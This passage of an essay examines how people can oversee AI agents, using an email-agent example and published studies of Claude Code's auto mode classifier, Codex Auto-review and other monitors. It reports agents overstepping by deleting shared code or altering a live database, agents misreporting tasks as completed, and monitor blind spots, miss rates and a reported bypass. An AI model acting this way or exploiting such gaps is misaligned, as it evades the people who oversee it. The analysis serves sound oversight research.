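That reading is reasonable, but asking more often on complex tasks doesn't show that the agent asks at the right moments. Complex tasks usually involve more decisions, so an agent that asked about one in fifty at random would also ask more often on them. Anthropic acknowledges that some questions may be unnecessary or badly timed, and that a feature called Plan Mode may affect the figures.

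The reasons for stopping are informative too. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of half a million completed turns by why the agent stopped.

| Reason Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before an action | 11% |

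Only about one in nine of the agent's stops was to get approval. Most of the others helped it do the task well or removed an obstacle, which is valuable but does little to keep the agent within its authority. An agent that is very good at asking which of two designs its user prefers could still delete something without asking.

To find out whether an agent asks at the right moments, people would have to check for both unnecessary questions and missing ones. They could count the questions whose answers changed nothing, then review a sample of the actions the agent took without asking and count those it should have asked about. The second count matters more for safety, and it requires a record of the agent's actions, not just its questions.

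### Undo, logs and random audits

A delegator who can undo an action doesn't have to approve it in advance, and may never have to consider it. If the research leader can cancel any appointment the agent makes, she can let it fill her calendar and correct the few entries she dislikes. But she has to notice a mistake while undoing it still helps, and a weekly summary may come too late. She also can't undo the leak of a manuscript.

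Logs need no attention until someone reads them, but they have to be readable. Baum and colleagues say that a system that produces a million justifications no human can read fails as a means of inspection, even if every one is correct. They want records that people can combine across many actions, because a pattern like the refusals to students doesn't appear in any single entry.

A log that the agent writes itself can be wrong. Baum and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported completing tasks when the state of the system showed they hadn't. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match what goes on inside it. The leader should therefore get her list of sent messages from the mail server and treat the agent's own account as an explanation of them.

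Random audits can catch mistakes she hasn't thought to look for. Suppose she reads 100 of the week's 1,600 messages, chosen at random. At 30 seconds each, that takes 50 minutes, compared with more than 13 hours for all of them. If 2% of the messages are bad, she has an 87% chance of picking at least one. If only six are bad, as with the manuscript, the chance falls to 32%. In either case, she also has to recognise a bad message when she reads it.

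An audit is therefore good for estimating how often the agent makes common mistakes, but it is likely to miss rare ones. To catch rare, serious mistakes, she would do better to read every risky message, such as those with attachments to outsiders, and sample the rest.

### Who would raise the alarm?

The delegator can also rely on other people to notice problems. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) compared two ways for the US Congress to oversee government departments. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress looks for misconduct itself. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up procedures for affected people and interest groups to complain, and responds when they do. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that fire alarms are more efficient, and that Congress can rely on them without giving up oversight.

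Random audits work like a police patrol, where the leader goes looking for problems. A fire alarm relies on other people to report them. For the email agent, that would be a student who complains about a refusal, or a collaborator who hears that confidential work is circulating. These people know things the leader doesn't, and relying on them takes none of her time until something goes wrong.

But people who notice a problem don't always have a reason to report it. Someone who has just received an interesting manuscript is unlikely to complain. A student may assume that the professor personally refused the meeting and not want to argue with the person who will grade their thesis. A journalist with nothing to lose may complain loudly about a justified refusal. If the leader relied only on complaints, she could end up treating journalists better without improving how she treats students.

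A complaint about the agent might not reach the user, because the agent manages her inbox and could file the message as low priority or send a polite reply. She needs a channel that bypasses the agent, such as a separate contact address at the bottom of every message it sends, with a note that an AI agent wrote the message. Baum and colleagues similarly argue that people affected by an agent's actions need a recognised right to challenge a decision and the means to use that right, as well as readable records.

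*Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) described a disagreement about delegation to officials. Some scholars assumed that officials would use their expertise to mislead legislators, and concluded that delegation amounts to abdication. Others saw how much oversight legislators carry out and assumed that it was sufficient. Similarly, having a complaints channel for an AI agent does little to show that oversight works. The delegator needs to know whether the people most likely to suffer from the agent's mistakes would notice and report them. If an agent only reorganises private files, the user may be the only person who could notice and report a mistake.

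### More autonomy for some tasks than others

People can combine these arrangements differently for different tasks. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes the controls for each of its five user roles, and the last column here adds a task for which the research leader might choose each role.

| User's role | What the agent does | How the user controls it | Email task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps on request | Does the planning and starts or approves every action | A difficult letter to a funder |
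| Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Edits anything and can take over at any time | Advice to a student |
| Consultant | Leads, and asks for preferences and expertise | Comments, pauses the agent and requests changes | Organising a workshop |
| Approver | Works alone until it is stuck or needs permission | Agrees or refuses, and supplies passwords | Sending documents to outsiders |
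| Observer | Makes all the decisions | Reads the logs and can shut the agent down | Filing newsletters |

Researchers have graded automation like this for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the idea to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work, and adopts the five roles for classifying the risks of a company's own agents. It calls for stricter governance at higher levels of autonomy. That is sensible for a company with hundreds of agents to classify, but tasks at the same level can carry very different risks. At the highest level, the email agent is harmless when it files newsletters but risky when it answers requests for manuscripts.

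To choose a level, the delegator could use what *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* calls an assisted evaluation. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it doesn't succeed often enough, a person gradually adds help, first only approving or refusing, then giving feedback, and so on until it does. The least help the agent needs to reach that success rate determines the level. The research leader could run this test on old messages whose right answers she knows. But a success rate counts all failures equally. The test also measures how much help the agent needs, and she may want more say than that.

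Tomašev and colleagues base the amount of oversight mainly on how much harm a failure would do and whether anyone could reverse it. They want agents to work without interruption when little is at stake or the outcome is fairly certain, and to ask for more of the person's attention when uncertainty is higher or something unexpected happens.

Reversibility alone is a poor guide to when an email agent should ask for approval. Anthropic found that only 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible, and gave sending an email to a customer as an example. By that standard, nearly everything the email agent sends is irreversible, so if it asked before every irreversible action, the leader would again be approving almost every message. She also has to consider the stakes, because a badly worded thank-you note can't be unsent but does little harm.

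The remaining problem is recognising high stakes, which *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists as an open question for agents that seek approval. For email, a few visible features may identify most high-stakes messages. Software can tell without much judgement whether a message has an attachment, goes outside the university or refuses a student's request. If software flagged 5% of the week's 1,600 messages for the leader and she spent 33 seconds on each, oversight would take her about two and a half hours a week, including the random audit and an hour for revising the agenda. Reviewing every message would take her more than 14 hours.

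An agent can also earn a higher level. Tomašev and colleagues propose giving agents with a good record more authority and less supervision, and automatically withdrawing their permissions if the record suddenly worsens or something suspicious happens. They point out that an agent could improve its record by accepting only easy tasks. The leader's agent doesn't choose its messages, but most of them are easy, so she should keep a separate record for each kind of message and raise the level only where the record supports it.

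### Do advance rules give only an illusion of control?

Baum and colleagues themselves raise the objection that all this produces paperwork instead of control, a result they call oversight theatre. The research leader has an agenda, a log and a schedule of audits, so an outsider would conclude that she is in charge. But the agent might be doing much the same as it would have done without them.

They reply that three features of their proposal make the illusion easier to detect. An agenda that gives reasons is harder to mistake for a box-ticking exercise, inspecting whole patterns of action differs from merely keeping records, and the delegator remains answerable whether or not she treated oversight as a formality. They concede that none of these features prevents the illusion.

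The first two features help only if somebody looks. The third could make matters worse, because a person who must answer for an agent that ignores her rules is in what Elish called a moral crumple zone. Baum and colleagues partly avoid this by making the provider answerable when the agent fails to follow a reasonable agenda. They also hold that people should postpone using a high-risk system if it needs this kind of oversight and current technology can't support it. This standard is demanding, but it follows from taking the objection seriously. A lower standard is enough for an email agent, provided its owner withholds from it anything she couldn't bear to have leaked.

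The objection is strongest against rules that nobody has tested. Baum and colleagues' own idea of control requires the agent's behaviour to change when the agenda changes, which suggests a test. The leader can add a rule against sharing unpublished work and then have friends ask the agent for some. She should include a few people who are entitled to it, to check that the agent hasn't started refusing everyone.

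Someone whose agent answers her messages can test whether it protects her unpublished work by sending it requests from invented people who shouldn't have that work. If sixty varied requests all fail, she can be about 95% confident, by the rule of three, that such requests succeed less than about 5% of the time. This holds only if the test requests resemble real ones and the agent doesn't treat them differently. If one in fifty ordinary messages asks for unpublished work, she would have to read about 3,000 of them to see sixty such requests.

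## Can another automated system do the watching?

An automated monitor can check an agent's risky actions without getting tired, and in Anthropic's tests it caught many more dangerous commands than people did. It works best when the agent can't influence the information the monitor receives and when the user has clearly said what the agent may do. But the delegator then has to trust a second system that they can't watch either, and that system may miss the same things as the agent.

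### How a request moves through auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode is a well-documented monitor of this kind. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering account from March 2026, describes the main steps:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead at once. So do edits to files in the project folder, which the user can review later.
2. Most other actions, including commands and requests to websites, go to a classifier, a separate AI model that allows or blocks them. It first gives a quick answer without reasoning, under instructions to block when in doubt.
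3. If the quick answer is to block, the classifier considers the same information again and reasons before deciding.
4. If it still blocks the action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person.

According to Anthropic's product documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, auto mode still applies a user's own rules except the broadest ones, such as standing permission to run any Python program. Those rules would let the riskiest commands bypass the classifier.

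The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its actions. The agent therefore can't persuade the classifier to allow something, and hostile text on a web page can't reach the classifier directly. But the classifier sometimes lacks a fact it needs. If the agent cancels a computing job by its number, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or made it up.

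### Why danger isn't the only test

Anthropic keeps a log of its agents' misbehaviour. In one case, an agent misread an instruction and deleted shared versions of some code. In another, an agent tried to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributes these incidents to overeagerness, meaning the agent was trying to help but did more than the user would have approved.

Danger alone doesn't distinguish overeager actions from legitimate ones, because the user may want files deleted. Anthropic tried a version of the classifier that received only the agent's actions. It missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked things users had plainly asked for.

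The classifier therefore also checks whether the user authorised the action. It is instructed to treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user approves it. If someone says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, the classifier should block the cancellation, because the job might belong to a colleague. The students who objected when an agent emailed a professor without showing a preview made a similar distinction.

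### What the slower check gains and loses

Anthropic measured wrongful blocks on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, and misses on 52 real overeager actions that employees had refused or someone had flagged afterwards.

| | Harmless actions wrongly blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Quick check, then slower check | 0.4% | 17% |

Adding the slower check nearly eliminated wrongful blocks, but it also meant that about nine of the 52 overeager actions got through instead of three or four. With so few cases, the true miss rate for both checks together could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

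If an agent takes 10,000 actions and ten of them are overeager, adding the slower check would prevent about 810 wrongful blocks but let through one more overeager action. The slower check is worth adding only if that extra miss does less harm than about 780 wrongful blocks. After a wrongful block, the agent usually has to try just once more, so the quick check alone might be better for an agent with access to a live database.

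But it would also bring back the interruptions. If the quick check wrongly blocked 8.5% of actions, a session would reach the limit of twenty refusals after about 235 actions. At 0.4%, it would take about 5,000.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. It found something that looked like permission, such as a related request or the approval of a similar action, but didn't check that it covered the action in question. A careless human assistant might make the same mistake. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions to fix the problem, but the drawbacks of each change outweighed its benefits.

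Anthropic concluded that auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all the checks, but "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully.

### Planted commands and flagged sessions

Anthropic planted dangerous commands among the approval prompts shown to 1,053 testers. In August 2026, it reported that auto mode blocked 89% of these commands, while the testers caught about one in seven. Auto mode's block rate did not change with session length.

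The testers and auto mode's classifier tended to miss the same commands. The testers refused 15% of the commands the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed (six out of 116). If both had reviewed every command and either could have stopped it, the share caught would have risen only from 89.0% with the classifier alone to 89.6%. A tired person is therefore a poor backup for the classifier, at least for commands like these.

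Anthropic also compared harm in real use between auto mode and manual approval. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how much harm each session did and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database, occurred in 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions and 6.3% of the flagged manually approved ones.

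These percentages cover only sessions that the safety systems flagged, so they don't measure how often ordinary sessions do harm. The selection could also create or exaggerate a difference between the two modes. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions in each mode, and 24 in each did serious harm and were flagged. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 auto mode sessions in total, many of them for attempts that the classifier had blocked, and 381 manual ones, the figures would be 2.4% and 6.3% even though the modes were equally safe. The selection could instead hide part of auto mode's advantage.

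People also choose their mode, and Anthropic's documentation recommends manual approval for sensitive work, so manual sessions may have involved live databases more often. Anthropic found the same gap at every level of severity it examined, which makes a chance result less likely but doesn't solve either problem. A fairer test would assign the mode at random and count the harm in all sessions.

### Automatic review becomes the usual arrangement

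On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The published test results cover only Claude Code. In other apps, the work may be harder to undo than a change to code, and the user may have no tests to run on it. By December, according to a later version of *Choose a permission mode*, new releases of Claude Code started in auto mode by default in interactive terminal and code-editor sessions on any plan.

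OpenAI released a similar feature, Auto-review, for its programming agent Codex in April 2026. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits which files and networks it can reach. When an action would go outside the sandbox, a separate reviewing agent decides whether to allow it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from the company's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven. Codex found another way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. With manual approval, it would have stopped 720 times.

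The reviewer is separate from the main agent because training rewards the main agent for finishing the task, which creates pressure to treat a request for permission as an obstacle. The reviewer only decides whether an action should go ahead. It approved 99.1% of real requests, but that rate alone is no better evidence of good oversight than the 97% approval rate of Claude Code's users. Its refusal of about 90% of the overeager actions in a set of artificial test cases is better evidence.

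### When a second system is an improvement

A monitor is most useful when it has evidence that the agent can't influence. Withholding the agent's explanations from the classifier helps, but a command's wording may not show what the command will do.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a monitor that observes the effects of commands instead. It runs each command in an isolated container, reports which files the command changed and what it tried to contact, and gives this report to a model that allows or blocks the command. If the model blocks it, the system restores the earlier state. In a test where the harm was hidden in ordinary-looking tools, 8% of tasks ended in harm with this monitor, compared with at least 35% with each of six existing systems. The monitor blocked only 1% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless.

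Auto mode was one of those six, but Wu and colleagues ran it with an OpenAI model as its classifier, so its score doesn't measure how Anthropic's product performs. Their method can't undo anything that leaves the container, such as an email, so they cut off the container's access to the outside network.

Automated monitors are also easier to measure than people. A developer can run one on thousands of actions whose right answers are known and repeat the test after every update, which nobody could do with the research leader's attention. But the developer has to report both missed unauthorised actions and wrongful blocks of legitimate ones. When Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave Claude Code's checker a stronger model, the checker missed one of 24 unauthorised actions instead of ten. But the new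 model refused to answer every time the slower check called it, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 legitimate actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134.

A measured error rate applies only to requests like those tested. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks whose aim was clear but whose limits were deliberately left unclear. Auto mode let through about four in five of the actions that went too far, partly because its classifier doesn't review edits in the project folder, which made up more than a third of all actions that changed something. Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because the tasks were so different. Someone who gives vague instructions should still expect auto mode to miss more than Anthropic's figure suggests.

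### When it only moves the problem

Adding an automated monitor makes a system much safer only if the two fail for different reasons. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous and the monitor misses 11% of dangerous actions. Then about one action in 9,000 does harm. But if the dangerous actions all come from a misunderstanding that the monitor shares, the rate stays close to one in 1,000.

The two systems might share a misunderstanding because they are similar models. Auto mode's classifier usually runs on Claude Sonnet 5, and the agent it checks is also a Claude model. Yang and colleagues' experiment suggests that missing information can matter at least as much as similarity. They ran the programming agents Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on ambiguous tasks like those in Ji and colleagues' study, and each product's checker approved more than half of the actions that went too far. Qwen Code's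 checker ran on the same model as its agent, yet it missed a smaller share of these actions than Codex's checker, which ran on a different model from its agent. The comparison is rough because each checker judged different actions.

Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke a limit that appeared in neither the user's request nor anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files but didn't say that colleagues' files were off limits. The agent chose a colleague's files to delete, and the checker had no rule against it.

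The researchers then added about a sentence to each request, stating which files or jobs the agent could touch, and submitted the same actions to the checkers again without carrying them out. The checkers now missed between about a tenth and a quarter of the actions that went too far. They also blocked fewer legitimate actions, and Claude Code's rate of wrongful blocks fell from 42% to 2%. When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the added limits, they proposed no actions outside those limits in 384 attempts.

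The researchers took these limits from the answer key, so the list was complete. Real users will forget some limits, as the research leader did when she did not tell her email agent that students come first. A second system with the same instructions would probably have approved the refusals too. Clear instructions are therefore more valuable with automated review, because both the agent and the monitor depend on them.

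Giving the checkers more facts about each target didn't make up for unstated limits either. For example, a checker can use the fact that a file belongs to a colleague only if it also has the rule that colleagues' files are off limits. In a common test procedure with nine models, the extra facts hardly changed the overall miss rate when the requests didn't state the limits, but cut misses from 9% to 1% when they did.

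A monitor can also make people less attentive, since someone who knows that every command is checked may stop reading the agent's work. Auto mode further reduces the user's involvement because, according to Anthropic, it nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. This means fewer interruptions, but a clarifying question is often the user's chance to state a limit they had forgotten.

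Control returns to the person at a difficult moment, when the classifier has just refused several actions and the person may not have looked at the work for an hour. Bainbridge's plant operators were in much the same position when an alarm went off. But a prompt that appears only after repeated refusals is more likely to deserve attention than one of fifty routine requests, and people seem to review better when bad requests are common. None of these studies measured how well people handle such prompts.

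### Who monitors the monitor?

Castelfranchi and Falcone point out that control requires trust in the control itself. So a user of auto mode has to trust the classifier, even though they can see only some of its mistakes. Claude Code lists recently blocked actions, so a user can find one that was wrongly blocked and retry it by hand. It can't list the actions that the classifier wrongly allowed, because the classifier didn't flag them.

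A company that adjusts its monitor in response to user complaints could make it too lenient over time. Users will complain more about wrongful blocks than about missed bad actions, because they mostly don't notice the misses. Regular tests on known bad actions guard against this, but users depend on the company to run the tests and act on the results.

Outside testers can help. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, worked with Anthropic to test auto mode with artificial attacks. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate across Apollo's tests fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had never had access to some of the attacks, so the improvement did not come only from fixing known cases. But this was a joint project, and Anthropic published the results in an announcement promoting auto mode. Ji and colleagues and Yang and colleagues tested auto mode independently, on much more ambiguous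 tasks, and got much worse results.

An employer could also use Yang and colleagues' method to run its own test. It could collect actions that its staff regretted allowing, submit them to the monitor without carrying them out, and count how many the monitor would have stopped. The employer might learn more from fifty real incidents in its own work than from a larger test based on someone else's.

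Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review, though a well-tested monitor, doesn't protect against an agent that deliberately hides its intentions. It reviews only actions that leave the sandbox, and a request from such an agent might look harmless.

### Should a fixed barrier do the work instead?

When auto mode launched in March, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) objected in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that AI-based protections are inherently unpredictable. He wanted agents to run in a sandbox that restricts files and network connections the same way every time.

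In August, after Anthropic published its comparison with human reviewers, Willison accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He was more worried about outsiders who hide malicious instructions in material the agent reads. Anthropic had reported that, in tests it commissioned from another company, none of 720 such attempts succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. Willison wanted more independent confirmation, and preferred to find ways of running agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

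Later that month, an outside researcher reported getting past auto mode in most attempts. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison concluded that a sandbox is the only safe choice wherever an attack is possible.

His objection is stronger for an organisation than for one cautious user. If a monitor misses 11% of dangerous actions and a company's agents propose ten of them in a year, there is a 69% chance that at least one gets through. A barrier with no gaps between the agents and the customer database would protect the database from all ten. Unpredictability is a reason to put a fixed barrier around anything the company must not lose, but it isn't alone a reason to prefer human approval to auto mode, because people are unpredictable too.

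But a barrier can't replace the monitor, because an agent can still misuse the access it needs for its work. Codex uses both, with the sandbox for routine work and the reviewer for requests to go beyond it. Claude Code's users can also combine them, but they have to set up the sandbox themselves. Anthropic's launch announcement in March recommended using auto mode in isolated environments, whereas the documentation now lists isolation as an optional extra layer.

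Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. This is more realistic than asking them to review every action, but they have to decide beforehand which changes are high-stakes.

Claude Code users can write a rule that makes the agent ask before running a particular command, even in auto mode, or one that forbids the command altogether. Telling the agent "don't deploy until I've checked" is less reliable. Auto mode's classifier treats that instruction as a reason to block the deployment, but it has to find the instruction in the conversation each time, and Claude Code may drop the message when it shortens a long session.
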